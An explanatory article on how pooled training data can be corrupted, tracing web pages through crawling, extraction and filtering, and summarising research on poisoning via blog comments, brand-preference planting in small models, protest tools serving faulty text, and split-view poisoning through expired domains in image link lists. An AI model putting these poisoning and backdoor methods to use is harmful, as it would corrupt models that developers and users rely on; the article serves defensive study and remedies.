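# Training data pooled from the web, hospitals and user devices: who controls each source and how it can corrupt a model

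## What it means to pool training data, and who can change each source

Pooled training data is data that an AI developer collects from many separate parties, such as websites, hospitals and people who use a keyboard app on their phones, to train a single model. Developers pool data because one party rarely has enough. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) describes it as common practice to turn to crowd workers, websites and partner organisations when a single expert cannot afford to label a large dataset alone. By pooling data, the developer gives up control over much of what the model learns from.

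Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, is a good example because its developers published what went into it. The paper *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a pool of 9.97 billion documents for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on general text). About 9.67 billion of them are web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly downloads public web pages and gives the copies away. The rest are academic PDFs, program code, mathematical texts and 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. Suppose one of those Wikipedia articles gives the wrong date for a battle. Who could have put the error there, and who could have removed it before training?

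A record is one item of training data, such as a document, an X-ray image with its diagnosis, a patient entry or a phrase typed on a phone. A source is a party or place that supplies a distinguishable part of the records, such as a website, a hospital or a phone. Pooling means training one model on records from many sources.

A model can be trained on records from many sources without moving them. In federated learning, each hospital or phone keeps its own data and sends a central server only changes to the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) includes local storage of the raw data in its definition. Usage differs on whether this counts as pooling. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes federated learning as training "without pooling or combining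 the data in any centralized location". A wider sense of pooling that includes federated learning is more useful for asking who controls the data, since a bad record on a hospital's own server can still change the shared model.

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training records to change how the trained model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that assigns the attacker's preferred label to any picture containing a small square of white pixels. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because test inputs do not contain the trigger.

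### Five parties with power over one record

The person who enters the data has the most obvious control over it. On Wikipedia that can be almost anyone, since only protected pages restrict who may edit. In a hospital it is the radiologist who labels a scan or the clerk who enters a blood result, and on a phone it is whoever is typing.

The host stores the record and serves it to others. The Wikimedia Foundation hosts the article about the battle, together with volunteer administrators who can delete or lock a page. The owner of an ordinary website can rewrite any page on it, including pages that somebody else wrote. If the owner lets the domain name lapse, whoever buys it decides what appears at the old address.

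Everyone downstream uses the collector's copy, so the collector decides which version of a source they get. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, so if an editor corrected the battle's date that April, the training data would still have the old date. Collectors also decide what to leave out. When the Olmo team crawled the web for academic PDFs, its crawler followed site owners' rules on what crawlers may fetch and did not bypass paywalls. Papers blocked by either could enter the pool only if the crawler could reach a copy elsewhere.

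The curator turns the raw copies into a dataset by extracting text, removing duplicates and discarding pages that look low-quality. In this step, the Olmo team reduced 252.6 billion crawled documents to 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original number. Among nearly identical pages, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. A copy on another site could therefore replace the original and bring any small changes the copier had made into the dataset.

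The trainer acts last, deciding how often the model trains on each record, if at all. According to *Olmo 3*, the team repeated the web pages that its quality classifier rated highest, up to seven times, and dropped the lowest-rated ones. Of the 6.67 million encyclopedia documents in the pool, no more than 4.24 million contributed any text to the main training run. Trainers can also rewrite the text. In a later stage, the team used Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rephrase mathematical web pages. The team also added about 3 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) of question-and-answer text built from Wikipedia. The main run had contained only 2.5 billion tokens of original encyclopedia text. If the wrong date survived, the model may have been trained on it mostly in sentences that no Wikipedia editor wrote.

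One organisation often fills several of these roles. The Olmo team collected and curated its PDFs and trained on them. A hospital in a federated project writes, hosts and curates its own records, and the trainer has to trust that the hospital did this work properly.

None of the five has to tell the others what it has done. A web page carries no reliable record of who changed it, and people whose text the curator deletes are not told. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, attributes the weakness of web-scale datasets to curators' and collectors' lack of control over the data. Part of its remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can reveal changes made after it was computed, but it cannot reveal errors that were already there,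 and general web crawls have no checked original to hash. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully.

### Random error, shared bias and deliberate corruption

A record can be wrong by accident, because its source is biased, or because someone made it wrong on purpose. Konstantinov and Lampert give the examples of laboratories that measure genetic data with different devices and crowd workers who mislabel items through incompetence or malice. The cause matters because more data affects each kind of error differently. Random error, in the definition NSA adopts, may distort any one result but "balances out on the average", whereas bias distorts results systematically.

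Suppose ten hospitals each contribute 1,000 temperature readings from patients whose true average is 37.0 °C. Each reading is off by about 0.5 degrees, too high as often as too low, and the errors are independent. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so for all 10,000 readings it is 0.5 divided by 100, or 0.005 degrees. If every hospital sends a hundred times as many readings, the error falls to 0.0005 degrees.

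If the thermometers at one of the ten hospitals read one degree too high, a tenth of the readings are off by a degree and the pooled average rises from 37 to 37.1. Adding more readings from all ten hospitals makes this average look more precise but leaves it at 37.1, because the faulty thermometers still produce a tenth of the readings.

Adding more data doesn't remove deliberate corruption either, but a person, unlike a faulty thermometer, can choose which patients' readings to change and by how much. If someone overwrote every reading at that hospital with 42 °C, the average would rise to 37.5, and a simple check would catch it. A more careful person could raise the readings of patients on one drug by a degree and lower an equal number of other readings by the same amount. The average would stay at 37.0, but a model trained on the data would learn that the drug causes fever.

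A trained model is more complicated than an average, and random errors can also make it less accurate, especially where records are few. Broadly, though, more data still helps against independent mistakes but does little against a fault that grows along with the data.

### Counting sources and records

Very different pools can be compared using three quantities. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) uses N for the number of sources, m for the number of records from each, and α for the share of sources that are corrupted. In the hospital example, N is 10, m is 1,000 and α is 0.1. If individual readings have random errors of typical size σ and each corrupted source shifts its readings by b, the pooled average has a random error of about σ/√(N × m) and a systematic error of α × b. Raising m reduces only the random error.

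Raising N reduces the systematic part only if the added sources are faulty at a lower rate than the existing ones. Adding ninety hospitals with sound thermometers would reduce α to 0.01 and the shift to 0.01 degrees. If one in ten of the new hospitals had bought the same faulty type of thermometer, α would stay at 0.1. If all hundred hospitals had bought it, α would be 1, and comparing their readings would not reveal the fault.

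α counts a source as corrupted whether the cause is malice, negligence or bias, all of which Konstantinov and colleagues allow for. A source with one altered record counts as much as a source whose records are all false. α equals the corrupted sources' share of the records only when all sources are the same size, as the 2020 paper assumes for simplicity. If one hospital out of ten is corrupted, α is 0.1 even if that hospital supplies half the patients. Whether a learner can withstand a given α depends on whether it still has access to each record's source, and the same paper proves several theorems about this.

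Pools differ widely in N and m. According to Avent and colleagues, a federated project among organisations typically has 2 to 100 participants, while a phone project draws on a population of one million to ten billion devices. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) still gives the same range for hospitals and banks. Participants in the smaller pools hold more data each. *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019) contrasts hospitals that train a shared chest X-ray classifier, each with a large store of images, with Google's phone keyboard, where each device holds little data. The table compares both with Wikipedia, an example of an open web platform.

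| | Open web platform (Wikipedia) | Group of hospitals | Population of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sources (N) | One site, tens of thousands of regular editors or about 7.3 million English articles, depending on the unit | 2 to 100 | 1 million to 10 billion, of which 100,000 to 10 million help to train one model |
| Records per source (m) | One for an article, millions for the site | Many | Few |
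| Who can write | Almost anyone, except on protected pages | Staff, and the machines they operate | The user, and the app that stores the data |
| Who checks | Volunteers and automatic programs, mostly after an edit is live | The hospital's own staff | Usually nobody |
| Typical error | Factual slips, outdated statements | Mistyped entries, wrong diagnoses | Typing slips, accidental taps |
| Typical bias | The interests and home countries of active editors | The hospital's patients, equipment and labelling habits | Owners whose phones are often charged, idle and online |
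| Can the trainer inspect records? | Yes, but far too many to read | Only if the hospitals hand them over | No |

The last row matters most for what a trainer can do about a fault. Anyone can download and inspect a suspicious Wikipedia article. Some hospital projects gather the records in one place, while in a federated project the central server never sees them. Even then, the trainer knows which hospital sent each contribution and can call it. With phones, in the setting that Avent and colleagues describe, the server cannot address an individual device, and most devices take part in a training task only once. The trainer therefore has neither the record nor a history of the party that supplied it.

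### What counts as one source

The Wikipedia column gives three values for N because "source" has no natural meaning there. If one person inserts the same false claim into 100 articles, α depends on what counts as a source. If the whole site is one source, α for Wikipedia goes from 0 to 1 by definition, which is useless because a site of that size always contains some bad edit. If each article is a source, α is only about 0.0014 per cent, but a trainer who believes whatever many sources agree on would treat one person's invention as a claim confirmed by 100 separate sources.

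If the trainer counts editors, the 100 edits count as the work of one party, which is closer to what happened. This is also harder, because an article mixes sentences by many editors and the trainer would need its edit history to separate them. The English edition has more than 55 million registered accounts, but one person can open several, so counting accounts is not the same as counting people.

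As one defence, NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which works to the extent that different people own those websites. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 33.1 million registered domains. The domain count is lower because one domain can contain many hosts. One owner can also register many domains, so even the lower count overstates the number of independent owners.

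## How a web page becomes training data

A page on any of those 33 million domains passes through five steps before a language model trains on it, normally without a person reading it. A crawler fetches the page, and an extraction program turns it into plain text. Rules filter out spam and pages in the wrong language, another program removes duplicates, and a classifier scores the remaining pages.

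Suppose the page is a hobbyist's blog post about restoring old radios, with a 900-word article and a dozen readers' comments below it. The hobbyist wrote the article, but anyone could have submitted the comments, and the web server sends both as one file.

### From the crawler to the corpus

Most open corpora (a corpus is the finished text collection a language model trains on) start from Common Crawl, an organization with about 18 staff. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, at least 64% of which had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive.

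The hobbyist can block the first step. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two lines in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, keep its crawler out. Otherwise Common Crawl decides how much of the site to collect, and it takes only a sample of most sites. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl told Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, a thread in the organisation's discussion group, that the size of a domain's sample depends on its harmonic centrality. This is the sum of 1/d over all other domains, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from that domain to this one. A domain that many others link to gets a large sample, while a new blog may get a handful of pages or none.

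Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), three of the organisation's engineers, point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. They modelled the monthly crawls from 2020 to 2025 as repeated draws from a changing population of domains. In the best-fitting model, every crawl reaches a stable core of about 40% of domains, while the rest appear in some crawls but not others. If the radio blog is outside the core, its presence in any one month's archive is partly luck.

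The crawler saves each page's HTML, the code that the server sends, which mixes the article and comments with menus, cookie notices and links. The developer then chooses an extraction program to separate the main text from the rest, and this choice changes which pages end up in the corpus. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran three widely used extractors on the same crawled pages and put the results through identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. Models trained on the three versions scored about the same on general language tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not notice the difference.

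The choice of extractor also affects what remains of a page. One of the three, jusText, usually drops tables. Li and colleagues trained models partly on pages with tables, then asked them questions about tables from Wikipedia. The model trained on text from the best extractor scored 11.9%, while the one trained on text from jusText scored 1.6%. If the hobbyist had put the voltages of a radio's valves in a table, a model might be trained on the article without them.

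The rules come next. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, they discard addresses on a blocklist, pages that are too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and pages with common spam phrases. A language classifier then keeps only English text, so it would remove a Polish post about radios, however good the post was. Together these rules removed 84.6% of the crawled documents, more than any other step.

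Removing duplicates eliminated most of the rest. The Olmo team had combined 104 crawls, which often contained the same page many times, and exact copies made up 67% of what the rules had left. Near-copies made up 23% of what remained after that. A last pass removed 14% of the text by deleting long passages that recur across the corpus, such as standard headers and footers.

The quality classifier then scores each remaining page by how closely it resembles the good examples from its training. The Olmo team used instructions with answers, plain-language explanations from a question forum and conversations with chatbots as the good examples, and a sample of ordinary web pages as the bad ones. The team sorted the scored pages into 24 topics and ranked each page against others on its topic, so the radio post is compared with similar posts. The classifier wasn't trained on pairs of true and false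 statements, so a confident, well-written error can score as well as a correct explanation.

Developers control everything after the crawl, but they often adopt each other's decisions. The Olmo team followed much of the recipe of DCLM, an earlier open data project, and reused DCLM's extracted text where it could. A choice one team made for speed or convenience can therefore shape other teams' datasets.

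### Comments from strangers

None of these steps is designed to distinguish the hobbyist's words from a commenter's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that a stranger plants in a comment would reach a corpus. They multiplied three probabilities, each of which depends on the page having passed the step before:

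P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

For the first factor, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of a comment system and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced existing comments on saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging about 37 words, without posting anything on live websites. The extractor used for Olmo 3 kept 71.9% of these planted comments.

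The third factor combines three filters that the team took from Olmo 3. The rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the language checks passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment is kept depends mostly on the article above it.

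The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pool. Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more documents than an attack on all of Wikipedia.

The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of the finished pool, so the two are not directly comparable. Because curation discards most pages, the surviving comments would make up a larger share of the pool than of the crawl. However, the share of crawled pages would reach 0.13% only if someone posted on every page with a comment system, which is unrealistic.

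The first factor is also uncertain. It counts every page with a comment system, including those that require an account. In a separate breakdown of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. Counting only those would reduce the 0.13% to 0.03%. But the same breakdown suggests that comments are more common than the formula assumes. It covered 100 archive files, and if each held about 21,400 pages, as files in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive did, about 17% of the pages had comments, five times the share in the formula. Applying both corrections gives 0.16%, which is close to the original estimate only because the corrections roughly cancel out.

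Even a small probability of inclusion, p, may be enough for an attacker who can post automatically. To get n documents into the corpus, the attacker has to try n/p pages. In other experiments, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. Getting that many into the corpus would take about 186,000 pages at the estimated rate, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible. However, their method could not detect spam filters or moderators on the websites' own servers, and these would raise the number of pages needed.

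They also used Common Crawl as a stand-in for AI companies' private crawlers and tested only one open curation pipeline. Other pipelines could let through more or fewer planted comments. Languages with little text on the web may be more exposed than English, since the same number of them would make up a larger share of the corpus.

Attackers can't get text into Common Crawl by buying advertisements, even though anyone can pay to put text on thousands of other people's pages. The server sends a page with empty slots, and a script in the reader's browser fills them after an automatic auction. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so it captures the slots empty. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in its archive.

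Running the scripts exposed little readable text in the ad slots. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, three quarters of the slots filled with content from another domain, which browsers isolate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but the samples the team inspected were Google search suggestions or stray program code, none of it written by advertisers. The test excluded sponsored articles and other advertisements that site owners place directly in the page.

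### What planted text did to small models

Planted text can enter a corpus without changing the model trained on it, so Graf and colleagues tested its effect on models separately. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into web text from the Olmo 3 corpus. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then trained models on these mixtures, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

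They tested each model on questions it had not seen in training. For each question, they compared the probability of an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability of the same answer with the two brand names swapped. Clean models preferred the planted brand 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how far each model exceeded the rate for a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three brand pairs. "Tuned" means after instruction tuning, a later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The team used only clean data for this stage.

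| Parameters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.001%, tuned | 0.01%, tuned | 0.1%, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, even the lowest rate shifted the largest model by 11 points. The effect at that rate grew with model size, but larger models also trained on more text, at about 40 tokens per parameter. The smallest model trained on roughly 26,000 planted tokens and the largest on 520,000, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of planted text.

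Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. There were only 20 test questions per brand pair, so a remaining shift of one or two points may be noise.

This is reassuring for mild preferences of this kind if the trend continues in models far larger than 1.3 billion parameters, which the study did not test. It does not show that tuning would remove a backdoor, because the tuning data may never trigger it. The test also measured the probabilities of fixed answers, not what a model would write when a user asked for advice on cars.

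### Faulty text from protest tools

Some people are already using their own websites to try to spoil training data. In January 2025, 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* described Nepenthes, a program that a pseudonymous coder had released to trap crawlers. It generates pages whose links lead only to more generated pages. Site owners can use it to protect their content or to waste a crawler's time and computing power.

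Poison Fountain is a web service that produces text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can pass on to crawlers. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project's aim, as stated on its website, is to damage AI systems. It also reported that a source had told *The Register* that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked whether such output reaches training data. They used Reddit posts to identify eight public addresses that were supposed to serve it, then searched for those addresses in the six Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026. Three of the addresses had supplied 564 distinct documents: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a similar trap on a blogger's website and 14 from Poison Fountain.

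The tools' own developers ran all three addresses. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archives. The researchers found another 4,353 documents on two websites that no Reddit post in their data had mentioned, both belonging to the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap. These numbers are tiny compared with the more than two billion pages in each crawl, but a search that starts from public posts will miss any site whose owner doesn't mention it publicly.

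Zhang and colleagues scanned more than 443 million documents from two of the crawls in FineWeb, a corpus that the AI company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl and released for others to train on. They found one generated page, which came from the Nepenthes maze. It was nonsense made of plausible fragments, but FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. FineWeb contains nothing crawled after June 2025, so it could not have included Poison Fountain, which came out later.

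Three annotators read 322 documents from Poison Fountain and found errors in 68% of them. One baseball report described a game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. One code sample was a valid, runnable program that saved an empty value whenever it had real data to save.

Automatic filters barely distinguish such code from ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the public filters of StarCoder2, an open project for training models on code. The filters passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain files, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the code that the annotators had checked, 66.5% was faulty before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. The filters check for duplicates, machine-generated files and odd formatting, but none of them tests what the code does. However, StarCoder2 collects code from repositories, so the result matters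 only if someone uploads the faulty files to one.

Results for prose varied much more. The table shows the share of documents kept by the published pipelines of FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older Google corpus.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
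| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The unfiltered pages have a low survival rate partly because most are not in English. Among the English ones, 33.2% survived FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8% survived C4's. FineWeb therefore removed Poison Fountain text more often than ordinary English pages, but it removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation, which most of the Poison Fountain text imitates. Nearly all the rejections came from a single rule about the form of the text.

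Learned classifiers did no better at recognising errors. DCLM's classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. This makes sense because developers train such classifiers on examples of good text, which neat explanatory prose resembles whether or not it is true. Zhang and colleagues also tested poisoned records from three published attacks that had changed models' behaviour. These records survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions.

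They did not train a model on the protest tools' output, so its effect on a model is unknown.

### Remedies and their costs

Graf and colleagues propose that developers either delete comments before extraction or filter them separately from the article. Deletion would close the route the researchers studied wherever software recognised the comments correctly. WordPress, the most common blogging software, runs on 85% of the pages with comments that they found, so recognising a few standard layouts would address much of the problem.

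But comments are sometimes the best part of a page. A reader of the radio blog may have pointed out that the hobbyist's wiring diagram is dangerous, and deleting the comments would leave the diagram without that warning. On a forum, users write almost everything. Filtering comments separately would keep more of them, though a filter that misses a false claim in an article will also miss it in a comment. Developers would also need the original HTML, because plain text that another team extracted earlier doesn't show where the comments begin.

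Giving less weight to every page with an open comment form is simpler, since the developer only has to detect the form, but it also penalizes honest websites. The hobbyist's article would lose weight because a stranger could have written below it, even if nobody did or the hobbyist deletes spam every evening. Small blogs would probably be affected more than publishers that require an account to comment.

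Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and flagging new user comments. This could reveal a sudden wave of similar comments across many sites. On a single page, the comparison reveals little, because honest comments also appear between crawls. Often there is also no recent copy to compare. Common Crawl fetched about a third of the pages in its August 2026 archive for the first time. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. The last copy of an old blog post may therefore be years old when someone plants comments on it.

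Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast anyone posts or check comments before they appear. That would stop much planted text before a crawler arrives, but the owner does the work while the AI developer gets most of the benefit. These measures don't help when the owner serves the faulty text. For such sites, Zhang and colleagues suggest using public posts about the tools as a warning. A blocklist built from these posts would take little work, but it would have missed the two Iocaine websites. Searching for known passages would not work against Poison Fountain, which writes new text for every request. None of the errors that the annotators confirmed occurred twice in 2,000 collected documents.

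Some developers already have language models rewrite web pages, which removes some kinds of planted text as a side effect. When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase pages containing planted text, strings of random characters survived in about 1% of documents and a backdoor's trigger phrase in 6.7%. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase preserves what a page claims, even when the claim is false.

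The remaining option is to check the content itself, and Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying factual claims and testing what code does. They tested six language models as checkers on the documents that people had annotated. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models matched the human verdicts at 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators matched each other at 0.92. Three of the models estimated the overall share of faulty documents roughly correctly but flagged different documents than the annotators did. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger one might do much better, but a developer would have to run it on billions of pages.

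## Wikipedia snapshots and link lists that change after they are checked

A check covers only the copy that somebody examined. By the time a developer downloads the data, the website may have a new owner, or an editor may have rewritten the article. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much training data strangers could change this way, both in image datasets distributed as lists of links and in text datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia. Their figures describe 2022 and 2023. Since then, several publishers have added safeguards to their lists, and the Wikimedia Foundation has replaced part of its copying process.

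### Image datasets made of links

Many publishers of large image datasets distribute a list of image addresses and captions instead of the images, because storage is expensive and copyright and privacy concerns discourage them from handing out other people's pictures. The five billion captioned images in LAION-5B, for example, would fill several hundred terabytes. A program has usually extracted each caption from the web page around the image. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs another program that downloads each image from its original website.

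Say the radio hobbyist's blog includes a photo with the caption "a 1938 valve radio", and a curator adds it to such a list in 2021. Two years later the hobbyist forgets to renew the domain name, and somebody else buys it. The list still contains the same address and caption, but the new owner can serve any picture there. A developer who downloaded the dataset in 2021 has a photo of a radio, while one who downloads it in 2024 gets whatever the new owner chose. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because they control the address for as long as they pay for it.

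To find out how many images were exposed, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from each of two data centres, once in May and once in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed to find it. They checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out those speculators already owned. They later added three datasets from 2023. In the table, the $1,000 column gives the minimum share of images an attacker could control for that sum. The last column shows which lists had a cryptographic hash of each image by 2024.

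| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Image hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added |
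| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | No |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | No |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | No |

Older lists generally contain more expired domains, but new lists can contain them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images, or about 750,000, for less than $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the links, so some of the earliest domains had expired before the release. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for about $60 a year.

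Expired domains matter only if people still download the lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets, logged the requests, and answered each one with an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. More than 800 downloads in six months met this test. Few people downloaded the largest lists in full, but other researchers had built smaller datasets from them, and anyone who downloaded those fetched images from the same URLs.

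### What 1,000 replaced images did

A domain's new owner controls the pictures on it but can't change their captions in the list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling the pictures is enough to corrupt a model. They replaced some images in their own copy of LAION-400M, so no one else received the altered data. They chose only images on domains that were for sale and kept within a budget of $1,000. They then trained OpenCLIP on the altered dataset. OpenCLIP is an open version of a model that learns from captioned images how well a text fits a picture.

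In one test, researchers tried to make the model give ten chosen pictures a wrong label. They replaced 1,000 images for each picture, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and succeeded with six of the ten. The second test targeted the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which relies on a model of this type. Again replacing 1,000 images per picture, they made the filter classify nine of ten harmless pictures as indecent. The fixed captions gave little protection because a list of 400 million entries already has many captions with the words an attacker wants.

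Six successes in only ten pictures are compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, and all the results came from a single training run. Still, they show that an attack can need far fewer images than are for sale. The $60 purchase would have covered about 41,000 images, but an attacker also needs suitable captions, so the cheapest domains may not be the useful ones.

### A search for real attacks

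An attack of this kind would leave behind a domain that changed hands after the dataset's release and now serves different images. Carlini and colleagues looked for such domains in two datasets and found no attack. For Conceptual Captions 3M, they had the original images to compare. Among domains with more than ten images, one had a new owner and visibly different images. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image. Comparing the exact files added two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and had re-encoded the images.

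The search was harder in LAION-400M because nobody had kept the original images, only numerical summaries of them. By August 2022, 183 million images differed measurably from their summaries. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. They could easily have missed a small attack, because 1,000 images replaced by an attacker would have been only one in every 183,000 that had changed.

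The faulty text that Zhang and colleagues later traced to protest tools did not come from expired domains either.

### Hashes and the good images they discard

A hash prevents split-view poisoning if the curator computes it when checking the image. The curator applies a hash function H, such as SHA-256, to the image file x and publishes the result, h = H(x), next to the link. The trainer downloads a file x′ and keeps it only if H(x′) = h. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody has shown a practical way to make a different file with the same number. The new owner of the radio blog could still serve a different picture, but the trainer's program would discard it.

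The same strictness makes the check reject many harmless images. Websites often resize, crop or recompress their images, or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with a new one from 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched exactly. A trainer who required an exact match would lose the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them harmless. An attacker could have bought control of about 2,600 images in that dataset for $1,000, so the check discards roughly 700 images for each one that such an attacker could have replaced.

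COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash, a more tolerant code that changes little when a picture is resized or recompressed. It guards against accidental changes, but a determined attacker can alter a harmful image until its hash matches that of the original.

A published hash also does nothing unless the download program checks the downloaded file against it. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but neither had an official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found that only one of the six could check the hashes. For the larger datasets, about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from one program, img2dataset. The researchers added an optional hash check to it.

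Carlini and colleagues also warned the publishers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets got SHA-256 hashes: the two Conceptual Captions lists and the four from LAION. LAION-400M's publisher made the check optional because, according to the study, many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. The three datasets from 2023 came out after the study's first version and still had no hashes.

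Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper in 2024 objected that the attack reveals no new flaw because it works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those protections. Both points are fair. The protections were well known, but using them means losing images, which gives publishers a reason not to require them.

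Even if a publisher provides hashes, the buyer of a model may not know whether the trainer used them. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for signed statements about AI systems and their data, reviews SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing the components of software. Both can record file hashes, but SPDX has no structured way to track versions of a dataset, and CycloneDX has no systematic way to link a dataset to a particular model.

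A publisher could avoid the problem by storing the images and distributing the copies it checked, but it would then take on the storage costs and legal risks that led publishers to use links.

### Bad edits that outlive their correction

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so developers use stored snapshots, which Wikimedia calls dumps. At the time of Carlini and colleagues' study, Wikimedia copied the English edition twice a month, on the 1st and the 20th, and each copy took nearly a day to complete.

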